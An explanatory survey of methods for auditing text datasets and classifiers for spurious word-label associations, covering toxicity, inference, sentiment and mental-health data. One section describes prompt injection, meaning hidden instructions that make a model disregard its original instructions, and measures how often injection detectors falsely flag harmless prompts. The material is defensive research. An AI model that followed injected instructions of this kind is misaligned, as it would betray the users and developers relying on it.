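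### How identity and topic words came to predict toxicity

An association that recurs in many datasets, such as one between an identity term and a label, can still be a bias. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias* (2019) lists three possible origins of associations with identity terms: the people who use a website, the way researchers choose comments, and the people who label the comments.

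The Wikipedia data probably contained too few ordinary uses of some identity terms. Dixon and colleagues checked 51 such terms and published figures for 13. "Queer" was five times as common in toxic comments as in all comments, and "homosexual" four times, while "feminist" was equally common in both and "heterosexual" was slightly rarer in toxic ones. If 9.6% of the training comments were toxic, as in the test set, about 58% of the comments containing "gay" were toxic. Those labels may all be correct, because people do use the word to attack others.

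Rare terms need more caution. "Transgender" was twice as common in toxic comments, but the published percentages imply that only about five of the 26 comments containing it were toxic. Chance alone would produce at least that many about one time in ten.

"Football" was associated with abuse in the topic-based dataset because of how the tweets were sampled. Abusive posts make up at most about 3% of Twitter, so researchers who want enough examples search for topics that attract abuse. This dataset included many tweets about women as football commentators, and a large share of them were sexist. Wiegand and colleagues trained a classifier on the dataset and ran it on 500 other tweets that mentioned football or sport. It labeled 70% of them abusive, although at most 5% were. Removing 25 topic words from the dataset lowered the classifier's F1 score from 80.5 to 74.7.

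Having many tweets from the same accounts made this worse. Two accounts wrote more than 70% of the sexist tweets in the dataset, and one account wrote 99% of the racist ones. In another dataset with biased sampling, almost 80% of the 256 mentions of "Jew" were in abusive posts, while 14% of all posts were abusive.

In other cases the labels themselves are doubtful. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) found that tweets in African American English were more likely to be labeled "offensive" or "abusive" in two large datasets, with correlations of 0.42 and 0.35. The researchers then asked new annotators to rate 1,351 tweets. Annotators given no further information said a tweet in this dialect could offend someone in 42.5% of cases. The figure fell to 33.1% when the researchers pointed out the dialect, and to 30.1% when they asked annotators to consider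 the author's likely race.

Sap and colleagues note that annotators may have answered differently partly to avoid seeming prejudiced, so the experiment does not establish which ratings were right. It does show a limit of testing a word by asking whether replacing it would change the label. If annotators mistake a dialect word for an insult, replacing it will change the label they give, and the word will look like a legitimate predictor.

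### Moderation data and systems in 2026

Newer training sets are designed to prevent the problem. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which presents a program that detects harmful requests, adds harmless counterparts to harmful prompts, so that terms like "malware", "suicide" and "chlorine gas" appear under both labels. It treats these words as relevant to the label but insufficient on their own. However, the harmless counterparts all tend to take a scholar's or defender's perspective and refer to real laws or cases, so an auditor should check whether the vocabulary they share now predicts "harmless". *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) tests for the problem directly with XSTest, a set of harmless prompts with alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a Python process.

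Identity terms still cause false alarms in some systems. In an example from *Safety-Flag* (2026), two of three older open models flagged a harmless sentence about coming out to one's parents. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) provide more systematic evidence in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*. They ran sentences from the web through four filters for training data and three guardrails (programs that screen a language model's inputs and outputs). Among sentences that at least one filter had flagged, Llama Guard flagged 38.1% of those with transgender mentions and 21.5% of those with cisgender mentions. Qwen3Guard flagged 68.3% and 43.6%, respectively.

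These gaps do not prove that the identity terms caused the flags. One filter, a plain list of sexual words, flagged 76.8% of the sentences that mentioned transgender people but only 48.5% of those that mentioned cisgender people. The same filter flagged 99.3% of the sentences that mentioned Central Americans, and Llama Guard flagged 95.9% of them. The guardrails' flags may have been due to the sexual vocabulary, the identity terms, or both. An auditor could separate these explanations by comparing sentences with the same sexual vocabulary but different identity terms.

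Two annotators read 500 of the sentences and would have kept about 90% of what the systems flagged. Stranisci and colleagues deliberately included many sentences on which filters and guardrails disagreed, so 90% probably overstates the error rate on ordinary text.

### Questions for each flagged word

An auditor can put the following questions to each word on the list, beginning with the labels, because the later answers depend on them.

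- Are the labels right? The auditor should reread a sample of the examples containing the word, with any context that the original annotators lacked. If the labels are wrong, the remedy is to relabel.
- Does the label usually survive if a similar word takes this one's place, such as another director, dish or group? If so, the word is irrelevant to the task and the association is a bias.
- If the word does matter, is it easy to write a natural example in which it appears with a different label? For "nobody", it takes only a premise about an empty street. If the dataset contains almost no such examples, a model can learn to ignore the rest of the text.
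- Which step of the collection could have produced the association? Candidates include the instructions, a search term, a template and a prolific author.
- Does the association also appear in similar text that someone collected in another way? If it disappears, it is probably an artifact. If it remains, it may still be a social bias that both datasets share.
- What will people use the dataset for? "Amazing" can stay in the training data for a program that sorts reviews, but it weakens a test of whether a model understands them.
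- Who bears the cost if a model relies on the word? A wrong guess about "Spielberg" misfiles a review, while a wrong guess about "gay" can silence the people whom the moderation is supposed to protect.

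## Checking whether a trained model relies on the words

A classifier may rely little on a word that is strongly associated with a label in the training data. Learning a rare word's association removes few errors, and another clue in the same texts may predict the label better. For example, most SNLI hypotheses containing "nobody" contradict their premises, so a model that compares the two sentences can label them correctly without giving the word special weight. A pretrained language model has also learned from other text, where the association may not hold.

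Ordinary accuracy does not show which clue the model used, so the auditor has to either find examples in which the word predicts the wrong label or change the input and see whether the prediction changes.

### Single-word inputs

The crudest way to change an input is to remove everything except the word. Gardner and colleagues did this in 2021 with ALBERT trained on SNLI and RoBERTa trained on RTE, a much smaller inference dataset. For each word, they made one input with the word as the premise and an empty hypothesis, and another with an empty premise and the word as the hypothesis. They averaged the probabilities that the model gave to the label in question.

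Gardner and colleagues assigned each word with at least 20 occurrences to the label for which it had the highest z-score. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest z-scores and the 50 with the lowest. On SNLI, the model gave entailment 14.7 percentage points more probability for the high-scoring words than for the low-scoring ones. The gap was 12.5 points for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. On RTE, the gap for entailment was only 2.2 points. They think this is because RTE has about a hundredth as much data, but the two models also differed, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of dataset size.

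The experiment supports the claim that words with slight deviations, such as "for" and "to", can affect a model. However, the result is only an average over 50 words, so some of them may have had no effect. Averaging the two inputs may also have made the effect look smaller, since SNLI's associations are mostly in the hypotheses.

Gardner and colleagues warn that a single word is a very unnatural input and that a model may treat the same word differently in a sentence. They tested single words because automatically swapping words within sentences would have produced mostly nonsense. An auditor can use these tests to choose words for further checks, but not to conclude that a model relies on them.

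### Usual and unusual labels

Serrano and colleagues left the texts intact and compared the model's accuracy on two groups of test examples that contain a given word. Examples in the first group have the label most strongly associated with the word in the training data, and examples in the second have any other label. A model that relies on the word should be more accurate on the first group.

Suppose that 30 test hypotheses contain "sleeping", whose usual label is contradiction, and that a model gives these results:

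| | Correct | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual label | 19 | 1 | 20 |
| Unusual label | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Total | 25 | 5 | 30 |

The model's accuracy is 95% on the 20 examples with the usual label and 60% on the 10 with other labels. Under the null hypothesis, its five errors fall at random among the 30 examples, which can happen in C(30, 5) = 142,506 ways. All five errors fall in the group of 10 in 252 of these, and exactly four do in 20 × 210 = 4,200. The probability of a result at least this lopsided is therefore 4,452/142,506, or 0.031.

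Serrano and colleagues call this a permutation test because it accounts for every way of rearranging which examples the model got right. A formula does this without any shuffling. The calculation is the same as in Fisher's exact test, with whether the model was correct in place of the class label.

To avoid running a separate test for each word, they pooled the 50 words with the highest z-scores for each label, leaving out stop words. An example that contains one word pointing to its label and another pointing elsewhere enters both groups. This overlap makes the groups more alike, which tends to hide a difference between them. The p-value is also no longer strictly exact, because the same answer counts twice.

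They trained RoBERTa-large three times, with different random seeds, on each of three datasets: SNLI, QNLI (deciding whether a sentence answers a question), and QQP (pairs of questions that may be duplicates). They also trained one small network per dataset from scratch. The table shows the p-values for ordinary training.

| Dataset | RoBERTa-large, three runs | Network without pretraining |
|---|---|---|
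| SNLI | 2 × 10⁻³⁵ to 2 × 10⁻²³ | 6 × 10⁻⁸³ |
| QQP | 2 × 10⁻²⁶ to 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ | about 10⁻⁶³⁸ |
| QNLI | 0.006, 0.024 and 0.053 | 3 × 10⁻⁶¹ |

The evidence that the models rely on the words is very strong on SNLI and QQP. On QNLI, which has the weakest associations of the three, only one RoBERTa run shows a significant difference at the 0.01 level, while the network without pretraining shows a very clear one. The same associations can therefore affect one model far more than another. An audit should report both accuracies alongside the p-value.

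A gap can also arise without any reliance on the word. Serrano and colleagues mention "favorite" in SNLI. A photo caption rarely shows what someone likes best, so hypotheses with this word should mostly be neutral, and some of the exceptions may be of poor quality. If those exceptions are mislabeled, a model's correct answers will be counted as errors in the unusual group. The auditor should reread a sample of that group before concluding that the model relies on the word.

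A model may also be better at recognising contradictions than at recognising the other two labels. In that case, there would be a gap for "sleeping" even if the model ignored the word. Pooling words from all the labels reduces this problem. For a single word, the auditor can compare the model's errors on examples that contain the word with its errors on examples that have the same labels but lack it.

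### Masking

Masking removes a suspicious word from a text or replaces it with a placeholder. *Leakage-Aware Calibrated Decision-Level Fusion for Mental-Health Text Classification* (Boulila, Varone and colleagues, 2026) uses masking to test a combination of three BERT-like models that sorts Reddit posts into anxiety, depression, schizophrenia and suicidal ideation. Many of the labels come from the forum in which a post appeared, and none are diagnoses. The models could therefore score well by recognising Reddit vocabulary or the name of the condition.

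The researchers masked two lists of words in the 22,380 test posts and measured macro-F1, the unweighted average of the four classes' F1 scores.

| Test posts | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.844 |
| Reddit vocabulary masked, such as "subreddit" and "throwaway" | 0.845 |
| Condition names masked as well, such as "anxiety" and "suicidal" | 0.753 |
| Only posts that name no condition, unmasked | 0.792 |

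The Reddit words occurred in 17.7% of the posts, and masking them made almost no difference. The model therefore barely relied on the listed words, but it could still have relied on subtler signs of a forum, such as its style of writing. The condition names occurred in 45.4% of the posts, and masking them reduced the score considerably. F1 fell from 0.764 to 0.537 for schizophrenia and from 0.884 to 0.800 for anxiety, but only from 0.969 to 0.965 for suicidal ideation. The schizophrenia figures are imprecise because that class had only 75 test posts.

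The fall to 0.753 probably exaggerates the models' reliance on the names. Boulila and colleagues point out that the models had never seen masked posts in training, so the unfamiliar input may have caused some of the drop. They prefer the figure of 0.792 for posts that name no condition. But people who do not name their condition may also write about different things, which weakens that comparison. Together, the two figures suggest a real but moderate reliance.

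Deleting even random words can change a prediction, especially when the decision is close. In another experiment, Boulila and colleagues deleted five random words from each post and classified the posts by a majority vote of three models. The combined prediction changed from right to wrong in 1.7% of the posts that all three models had originally classified correctly, and in 11.6% of the posts that only two had. An auditor who masks suspicious words should therefore also mask the same number of random words in the same texts and compare the results, to separate the effect of the suspicious words from the effect of damaging the text.

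In inference tasks, masking a word such as "not" can change the correct label. The check works only if the label stays the same, which usually requires rewriting the sentence.

### Finding patterns and writing them as code

Ravuru and Srivastava automated this rewriting in UNMASK, which first searches a dataset for suspicious patterns and then tests whether a model uses them. For MultiNLI, they started with 5,000 examples, balanced across the three labels. They gave these to GPT-4o, a language model, in batches of 40 and asked for up to five superficial patterns per batch. They withheld the labels, so GPT-4o could not fit the patterns to them.

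For each pattern, GPT-4o also wrote a line of code that returns true or false for any example. One line, for instance, returns true if the hypothesis contains "never", "no", "not" or a similar word. Code gives the same answer every time and takes almost no compute to run on a whole dataset. Ravuru and Srivastava used another language model, Qwen3-32B, to detect ten test patterns directly. Its answers matched the code's in 93.9% of cases overall, but in only 84.8% when a pattern combined several conditions.

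The search produced 625 candidates, and removing duplicates left 395. Qwen3-32B then checked each line of code against its description and sent faulty lines back to GPT-4o for repair, after which 301 candidates remained. Merging similar patterns that matched mostly the same examples reduced the number to 172.

The statistical stage used 70% of the examples for discovery and 30% for confirmation. In the discovery part, Ravuru and Srivastava ran Fisher's exact test on every combination of pattern and label, with a Benjamini-Hochberg correction at 5%. They kept combinations with an odds ratio of at least 1.5 and at least five matching examples. They then required each association to be significant again in the confirmation part, with an odds ratio of at least 1.5.

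Ravuru and Srivastava also excluded patterns that occurred in more than 90% of a label's examples, which might be part of the label's definition, and patterns with p(l|w) below 0.35. They ranked the remaining patterns by an equal mix of odds ratio, coverage and p(l|w), removed those that closely overlapped, and kept the top ten.

A reader still has to check the code, because a pattern's description can be inaccurate. One of the ten patterns is described as "contradictory absolute terms" in both sentences, but its code returns true when just one of the two sentences contains "never", "none", "nothing" or "nowhere", even if the other contains no absolute term.

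### Screening the model's mistakes

Before making edits, UNMASK checks whether the model makes the kind of mistake that relying on the pattern would cause. For a pattern associated with contradiction, it takes the examples that contain the pattern but have a different correct label. It then compares how often the model wrongly predicts contradiction on these examples with how often it does so on examples without the pattern.

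Suppose a model predicts contradiction for 45 of 300 non-contradictions with a negation, or 15%, and for 150 of 3,000 without one, or 5%. The two-proportion z-test divides the difference by its standard error, using the overall rate r of 195/3,300:

z = (0.15 − 0.05)/√(r(1 − r)(1/300 + 1/3,000)) = 7.0.

UNMASK requires a one-sided p-value below 0.01, which means a z-score above 2.33. All ten MultiNLI patterns met this threshold on both BERT and RoBERTa. Meeting it does not prove that a pattern caused the mistakes, because sentences with a negation, for example, may share other properties that mislead the model.

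### Editing the pattern out

To test for causation, UNMASK has GPT-4o rewrite examples so that the pattern disappears but the correct label stays the same. If the premise is "The museum opens every Monday", the hypothesis "The museum never opens on Mondays" might become "The museum stays closed on Mondays", which is still a contradiction but doesn't contain "never". UNMASK then runs the pattern's code to confirm the removal, and Qwen3-32B labels the new pair without being told the correct label. If either check fails, GPT-4o receives feedback and tries again.

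The trained model then classifies the original and the edited version. For each pair, UNMASK calculates

Δp = p(label | edited text) − p(label | original text),

where the label is the one associated with the pattern. If the model relies on the pattern, Δp should be negative on average. A paired t-test divides the mean of Δp by s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of Δp and n is the number of pairs. Ravuru and Srivastava count a pattern as confirmed if the mean drop is more than 3 percentage points and the p-value is below 0.01.

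They trained each model three times and reached the same verdicts every time. The table gives the p-values for one run of each model.

| Pattern | Label | Odds ratio | Pairs | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two words in common | Entailment | 3.5 | 106 | 0.000005 | 0.000005 |
| More than 50% of words in common | Entailment | 3.2 | 188 | 0.00001 | 0.00004 |
| More than 40% of the combined vocabulary in common | Entailment | 3.1 | 141 | 0.0002 | 0.0006 |
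| Negation in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.9 | 421 | 0.00000002 | 0.00003 |
| "Never", "none", "nothing" or "nowhere" in just one sentence | Contradiction | 5.6 | 152 | 0.00001 | 0.008 |
| Hypothesis more than 1.5 times as long as the premise | Neutral | 3.3 | 93 | 0.00007 | 0.003 |
| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in the premise, "no" or "none" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.4 | 78 | 0.003 | 0.91 |
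| "And", "but" or "however" in the premise, "never" or "always" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 3.4 | 75 | 0.001 | 0.10 |
| Absolute words in both sentences, negative in only one | Contradiction | 8.1 | 47 | 0.007 | 0.17 |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise, "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.0 | 27 | 0.11 | 0.14 |

UNMASK confirmed nine patterns on BERT and six on RoBERTa. Three of the patterns are versions of word overlap and most of the others involve negation, so they amount to about three kinds of shortcut. Removing the overlap patterns caused the largest drops, averaging 11 to 15 points.

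The odds ratio was a poor predictor of which patterns UNMASK could confirm. UNMASK did not confirm the pattern with the highest odds ratio, 10, on either model. Ravuru and Srivastava believe that the models do not use this pattern, but this is their least supported conclusion, and it is safer to say only that the test did not confirm its use. The average drop was 7.4 points, almost the same as the 7.9 for negation in general. With only 27 pairs, the test had a power of 0.34 for an effect of the observed size. It would need about 120 pairs to have an 80% chance of confirming such an effect at the 0.01 level.

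The same caution applies to the three patterns confirmed only on BERT. A significant result on one model and a non-significant result on another do not prove that the models differ, although Ravuru and Srivastava call RoBERTa immune to these patterns because its average drops were below 3 points. Both models classified the same edited pairs, so an auditor could test directly whether their changes differ.

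### Sentiment and toxicity

Ravuru and Srivastava also tried UNMASK on two sets of film reviews, SST-2 and IMDB. The statistical stage found ten patterns in each, mostly lists of words such as "excellent" and "wonderful", with an average odds ratio of about 5. Thirteen of the 20 occurred often enough to test by editing, and UNMASK confirmed none of them. The average change was 0.3 points on SST-2 and 0.7 on IMDB.

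They expected this because sentiment words are part of what the task measures, but that explanation is incomplete. A model that makes proper use of "excellent" should also react when the word disappears, unless something else in the text conveys the same sentiment. The edits had to preserve the sentiment, so the rest of the review, or the new wording, could still express praise. IMDB reviews are also long, averaging about 231 tokens, so one word rarely decides the prediction. The result, which comes from a single training run, suggests that BERT did not depend on these exact words, but it does not show that they were legitimate clues.

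On CivilComments, a collection of online comments labeled for toxicity, UNMASK confirmed all ten of its patterns on both models. Six included names of religious, ethnic or sexual groups, and removing them lowered BERT's predicted probability of toxicity by 43 to 52 points. The largest drop, 67 points, was for insults such as "idiot" and "stupid", which are surely relevant to toxicity. The edits can therefore confirm both legitimate and illegitimate clues.

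### What else the edits change

Rewriting a sentence changes more than the target pattern. The new sentence may be longer, less natural or closer to the wording of the premise, and any of these could affect the prediction. When several patterns occur in one example, UNMASK usually removes them all at once and attributes the measured drop to each one that disappears. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that the drop is therefore an upper bound on the contribution of any one pattern. When they removed patterns one at a time on CivilComments, interjections no longer passed the test on BERT (p = 0.068).

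Errors in the labels are a more serious risk. One human reviewer checked 100 accepted edits and found that the label was still correct for 49 of 50 comments but, by a strict standard, for only 45 of 50 inference pairs. In some of the failures, GPT-4o had softened the meaning, for example by changing "never" to "rarely". This can turn a contradiction into a neutral pair, in which case even a perfect model would lower its probability of contradiction. If 10% of the edits changed the label and the model's probability for the original label fell from nearly 1 to nearly 0 each time, the average drop would be about 10 points, more than three times UNMASK's threshold, even if the model didn't rely on the pattern at all.

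The problem is probably smaller than it appears, since the reviewer considered all five inference failures borderline. RoBERTa's results also help to rule it out for the pattern with "no" or "none" in the hypothesis and "there" or "is" in the premise. RoBERTa's predictions hardly changed on the same edits that affected BERT. If many of those edits had changed the correct label, RoBERTa's predictions should have changed too.

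An auditor can limit both risks by having people check the edited examples and by adding a control group with edits of similar extent that leave the pattern in place. A full run on MultiNLI, including the search for patterns, cost Ravuru and Srivastava about $10 in language model fees.

UNMASK can only test patterns that fit in a line of code, so it misses biases of topic or style. It also only removes patterns, so it does not test whether adding a suspicious word to texts that lack it can push the model towards the label.

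### False alarms in prompt-injection detectors

Prompt injection is an attack in which someone hides instructions in a text to make a language model disregard its original instructions. Many developers put a detector in front of the model to block such texts. If the detector relies on attack vocabulary, it will also block harmless texts that contain it, such as a question about how system prompts work. Counting false alarms on these harmless texts is a version of the check with unusual labels, and researchers have collected data for this purpose.

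*PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) discusses NotInject, an earlier dataset of this kind. A language model wrote its harmless prompts, which are seeded with words associated with injection attacks. NotInject's makers attributed detectors' false alarms to shortcuts based on these words, and warned that seeded prompts may understate the problem on realistic text from varied fields.

Shire and Kim therefore added prompts that were not written in order to contain trigger words. They chose 872 from three public collections by subject, such as security, instructions or system prompts, regardless of whether any detector flagged them. They wrote another 600 to resemble attacks as closely as possible without malicious intent. The table shows the share of these prompts that three detectors, trained on the benchmark's own training data, flagged as attacks. The figures for the first two detectors are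 averages over five training runs.

| Detector | Prompts from public collections | Purpose-written prompts |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 31% | 48% |
| DistilBERT | 46% | 48% |
| TF-IDF with logistic regression | 46% | 33% |

On the ordinary test set, DeBERTa flagged only 1.2% of harmless prompts and had an F1 score of 0.988, so the usual evaluation would have missed the problem. A second annotator, who did not know the original labels, agreed with the first on whether 199 of 200 sampled prompts were harmless, so faulty labels cannot explain the false alarms.

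The detectors also made these errors with high confidence. In one run, DeBERTa gave 32% of the harmless prompts in this test an attack probability of at least 0.9, and few prompts had probabilities in the middle of the range. Raising the threshold therefore helped little. None of the three detectors had a threshold that kept F1 at 0.95 or more while flagging at most 10% of the prompts from public collections.

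A simple list of keywords and phrases flagged 23% of the harmless prompts, although it caught only 3.5% of the attacks in the ordinary test set. Shire and Kim take this as evidence that security vocabulary causes many of the false alarms. But they have not tested which features the trained detectors use, and they found that an attack-like structure mattered more than the prompt's source. When they padded harmless prompts with other text, put them into a data format or gave them an official-looking opening, DeBERTa flagged 81% of them. To isolate the effect of vocabulary, an auditor would have to replace the suspicious words and leave the structure unchanged.

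Two detectors from other developers, tested at their default settings, flagged 22% and 80% of the harmless prompts. Two general safety classifiers flagged 15% and 18% but missed more than half of the attacks. These rates come from deliberately difficult prompts, so they do not predict how often a detector would block ordinary users.

In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) used NotInject to vary the number of trigger words. Three families of general safety classifiers, Qwen3Guard, WildGuard and Granite Guardian, flagged more harmless prompts as the number of trigger words increased. A rising false-alarm rate is better evidence of reliance on the words than a single high rate, although prompts with more trigger words may differ in other ways. The researchers' own classifier, LLaDA-Guard, raised no false alarms at any number of trigger words. It compares how well the labels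 "safe" and "unsafe" each account for the whole text, rather than predicting a verdict directly.

LLaDA-Guard still had this problem on PHTest, a set of harmless prompts that look dangerous, such as "how to kill a mosquito". It flagged 12% of them, compared with 23% for WildGuard and 5% for Llama Guard 3. The largest version of ShieldGemma flagged only 2%, but probably because it rarely flags anything. Its average F1 on six datasets of safe and unsafe text was 0.36, compared with 0.85 for LLaDA-Guard.

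## Changing the dataset

If a flagged word is a bias and a trained model relies on it, the auditor can remove, add or edit examples until the word no longer predicts the label. The auditor can calculate how many changes this takes from the counts in the single-word tests. Suppose n examples contain the word, k of them carry the label, and the label's base rate is p0. To bring the label's rate among examples with the word down to p0, the auditor can either remove examples with both the word and the label until p0(n − k)/(1 − p0) of them are left, or add k/p0 − n examples that contain the word but have other labels.

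The table applies this to contradictions in SNLI, using counts from earlier sections and a base rate of 1/3.

| Word or phrase | Examples | Share in contradictions | Contradictions to remove | Other examples to add instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "nobody" | 2,381 | 99.5% | about 2,360 | about 4,720 |
| "is sleeping" | 3,737 | 86% | about 2,950 | about 5,900 |
| "in the" | 33,127 | 42% | about 4,300 | about 8,600 |

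Removing examples would leave only about 20 that contain "nobody". Gardner and colleagues warn that filtering can nearly delete such a word from the data, and they find it unsatisfying to discard a whole example because of one word. Removing an example also changes the counts of every other word in it, so the auditor cannot work through the list one word at a time.

### Filtering by z-score

Wu and colleagues deal with the changing counts by building a new dataset in batches and recalculating the z-scores as it grows. Their algorithm, z-filtering, works as follows:

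1. Start with an empty set of accepted examples.
2. Calculate the z-score of every feature for every label in the accepted set, and list the k features with the highest scores for each label.
3. Take the next batch of candidates. Reject an example if it has a feature on the list for its own label, and accept it otherwise.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are no candidates left.

If too many of the accepted examples with "nobody" are contradictions, the word goes on the contradiction list. The filter then rejects further contradictions with "nobody" but still accepts neutral or entailed examples with it. As these accumulate, the word's z-score falls and other features take its place on the list.

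The features include words, word pairs, simple measures such as length, and the prediction of a BERT model that is given only the hypothesis. This prediction can capture combinations that single words and word pairs miss. The list always contains k features per label, however low their scores, so the algorithm will keep rejecting examples even when no association in the accepted set is significant.

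Filtering shrinks the dataset, so Wu and colleagues added examples generated by GPT-2, a 2019 language model that they had trained on the original examples. At first, z-filtering rejected about 85% of the examples that GPT-2 generated after training on SNLI, because the model had learned the dataset's artifacts. Adding its unfiltered output would have strengthened those artifacts. Wu and colleagues therefore trained it further to imitate the SNLI examples that the filter accepted and to avoid the words that had caused rejections. They also discarded generated examples if a RoBERTa-large model assigned low confidence to their labels.

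They then made three new versions of SNLI and of MultiNLI and trained BERT on each. SNLI-hard contains the SNLI test examples that a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong. HANS contains inference pairs in which shared words and similar structure are misleading. Guessing gets 50% of them right. The HANS results are for models trained on MultiNLI.

| Training data | Size of SNLI version | SNLI test | SNLI-hard | HANS |
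|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 549,367 | 90.5% | 80.3% | 54.4% |
| Original, plus generated examples without its listed features | 1,142,475 | 90.7% | 81.8% | 62.6% |
| Original and generated examples, filtered separately | 933,085 | 88.1% | 82.8% | 65.1% |
| Filtered original, plus generated examples without its listed features | 927,906 | 88.1% | 82.8% | 67.7% |

Filtering the original examples gave the largest gains on the hard sets but lowered the score on the ordinary SNLI test by 2.4 points. The model did not necessarily become worse at inference, because relying less on the artifacts also loses some easy points on that test.

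These results do not isolate the effect of filtering, because the new SNLI versions were also 1.7 to 2.1 times as large as the original and a stronger model had checked the added examples. Both differences may have improved BERT's scores. The HANS scores also varied widely between training runs, with standard deviations of up to 5.9 points.

The gains were smaller for stronger models. On SNLI-hard, the filtered data added 2.5 points for BERT, 1.7 for RoBERTa-base, 1.5 for RoBERTa-large and 1.2 for ALBERT-xxlarge. On the hard part of MultiNLI's main test set, RoBERTa-large gained 0.25 points and ALBERT gained nothing, though both gained almost 3 points on HANS. These models date from 2018 to 2020, and the trend gives little reason to expect large gains for the much stronger models of 2026.

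### Filtering by how a model learns

A filter can also weaken word-label associations without counting any words. Dataset cartography, a method from 2020, trains a model on a dataset and records the probability the model gives to each example's correct label after every pass through the data. If this probability keeps changing, the example counts as "ambiguous".

Gardner and colleagues took the ambiguous examples in SNLI, balanced their labels, and compared them with a random sample of the same size. The ambiguous set had far fewer significant words. The difference held across the range from rare words with strong associations to common words with slight associations.

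This is probably because a model quickly learns to label examples that contain a giveaway word, so few of them end up in the ambiguous set. Earlier work found that models trained on ambiguous examples generalise better than models trained on all the data. This fits the view that word-label associations are harmful, but the ambiguous examples may also differ from the others in other ways, such as how much reasoning they require. The method also discards about three quarters of SNLI, and the examples it keeps depend on which model was trained.

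### When edits remove an association

Editing keeps an example but changes some of its words, and often its label too. Gardner and colleagues used their model of biased collection to work out when editing removes an association. In this model, with a rejection probability of r, a review that contains the word is positive with probability 1/(2 − r), while a review without it is positive with probability 1/2.

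An editor now picks reviews at random, changes some words and relabels the results. Among the edited reviews that contain the word, let e be the share whose originals lacked it, and let s be the share whose label changed. Gardner and colleagues call s the edit sensitivity. The originals of these reviews were positive with probability

q = (1 − e)/(2 − r) + e/2.

The edit keeps a positive label with probability 1 − s and turns a negative one positive with probability s, so an edited review with the word is positive with probability q(1 − s) + (1 − q)s. Subtracting one half and simplifying gives

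excess after editing = r/(2(2 − r)) × (1 − e)(1 − 2s).

The fraction r/(2(2 − r)) is the excess in the original data, and the rest of the formula shows how much of it remains after editing. The remaining excess is zero in only three cases. If r = 0, the original data had no bias to remove. If e = 1, the editor inserted the word into every edited review that contains it, which is impractical for all the words of a language at once. The third case, s = 1/2, is the practical option, and it means that the edits should change the label half the time.

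The result depends on the strong assumptions that words occur independently of one another and that whether an edit changes the label does not depend on which words are edited. Human edits do not meet these conditions. Replacing "amazing" with "dull", for example, changes a review's label because of the words involved. Gardner and colleagues acknowledge this and offer the result as a guideline. They recommend that editors change the label about half the time, for reasons unrelated to which words they edit, and keep testing the data as they go.

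They compared this guideline with two sets of examples edited by hand for an earlier project. In BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about paragraphs, the median sensitivity over all words was 0.43. According to the formula, a sensitivity of that size should leave at most 14% of the original excess. Many words in the original questions were associated with the answer "yes", while almost all words in the edited questions were within the range expected by chance.

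The repair was probably uneven, because the mean sensitivity was only 0.35, and at that value up to 30% of the excess would remain. Part of the original problem may also have been a surplus of "yes" answers overall, which would make many words appear more often with "yes" than with "no". Changing labels would reduce that surplus.

In the IMDb film reviews, every edit reversed the label, so the sensitivity was 1.00 for every word. The formula then gives 1 − 2s = −1, so a word that the editors left in place should become associated with the opposite label. But the edited reviews showed much the same associations as the originals. Dependence between words and edits can explain this. Editors remove words like "amazing" to make a review negative and add them to make one positive, so words of praise stay associated with the positive label.

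The one-half guideline applies to edited examples on their own. If the auditor also keeps the originals, it is better to leave the suspicious word in place and change the label every time. In the two-label model, the edited examples then have the opposite excess, which cancels out the excess in the originals.

### Rewriting the premise

Román Jaimes uses this kind of cancellation on SNLI. He selects hypotheses that contain the phrases with the highest log-frequency LMI and has a language model rewrite only their premises so that the labels change. The hypothesis "The boys are outside" originally had a premise about two boys jumping on a trampoline. Moving the trampoline inside turns the entailment into a contradiction. "A tall human standing" becomes an entailment once the premise describes the man as tall.

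GPT-5-mini wrote the new premises, changing as few words as possible. It turned entailments into contradictions and contradictions into entailments. It turned half of the neutral examples into entailments and the other half into contradictions. GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash then checked every new pair, and Román Jaimes kept only those that passed both checks.

He combined the rewritten examples with their originals, so the share of contradictions among examples with "nobody is" fell from 100% to 50%. He describes this as chance level, but the task has three labels, and "nobody is" still never occurs in a neutral example. Only about a sixth of the combined examples are neutral, compared with a third in SNLI.

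A hypothesis-only model got 49.3% of the validation examples right. It must give the same answer to both versions of an example, and the two versions have different labels, so its accuracy cannot exceed 50%. Nguyen's automated augmentation, which ignored the flagged words, had lowered hypothesis-only accuracy by only about one point on different test data.

Román Jaimes took an ELECTRA-Small model already trained on SNLI and trained it further, either on the new set alone or on the new set plus an equal number of SNLI examples. Each pass over the mixture used a new random sample from SNLI. Consistency is the share of pairs in which the model labels both versions correctly.

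| Further training | Accuracy on SNLI | Accuracy on validation pairs | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.4% | 81.6% | 63.5% |
| New set alone | 84.1% | 90.4% | 81.0% |
| New set and SNLI | 88.4% | 90.3% | 81.0% |

Training on the new set alone lowered accuracy on SNLI by 5.3 points, and the drop grew with the number of examples. Román Jaimes attributes this to forgetting, though the shortage of neutral examples may have contributed. Training on the mixture cut the drop to one point without reducing consistency.

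A gain of 17.5 points on 468 validation pairs is too large to be chance. But the validation pairs came from the same pipeline as the training pairs, with the same writer, the same judges and some of the same phrases, so the gain could come from a new shortcut. A phrase like "nobody is" points to the right label in the original examples and the wrong one in the rewritten examples. A model that could recognise GPT-5-mini's premises could therefore follow the phrase in the originals and go against it in the rewritten examples. There is no evidence that ELECTRA did this, but an auditor should check whether a classifier can tell the two kinds of premise apart, and should measure consistency on pairs that people wrote.

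### Balancing words during writing

Keeping associations out of a dataset may be easier than removing them later. Gardner and colleagues suggest showing writers pictures instead of text, or giving them random words to include, so that the prompt is less likely to lead them all to use the same words. Wu and Wei, who had found many public safety datasets too easy for their purpose, counted words while their own examples were being written.

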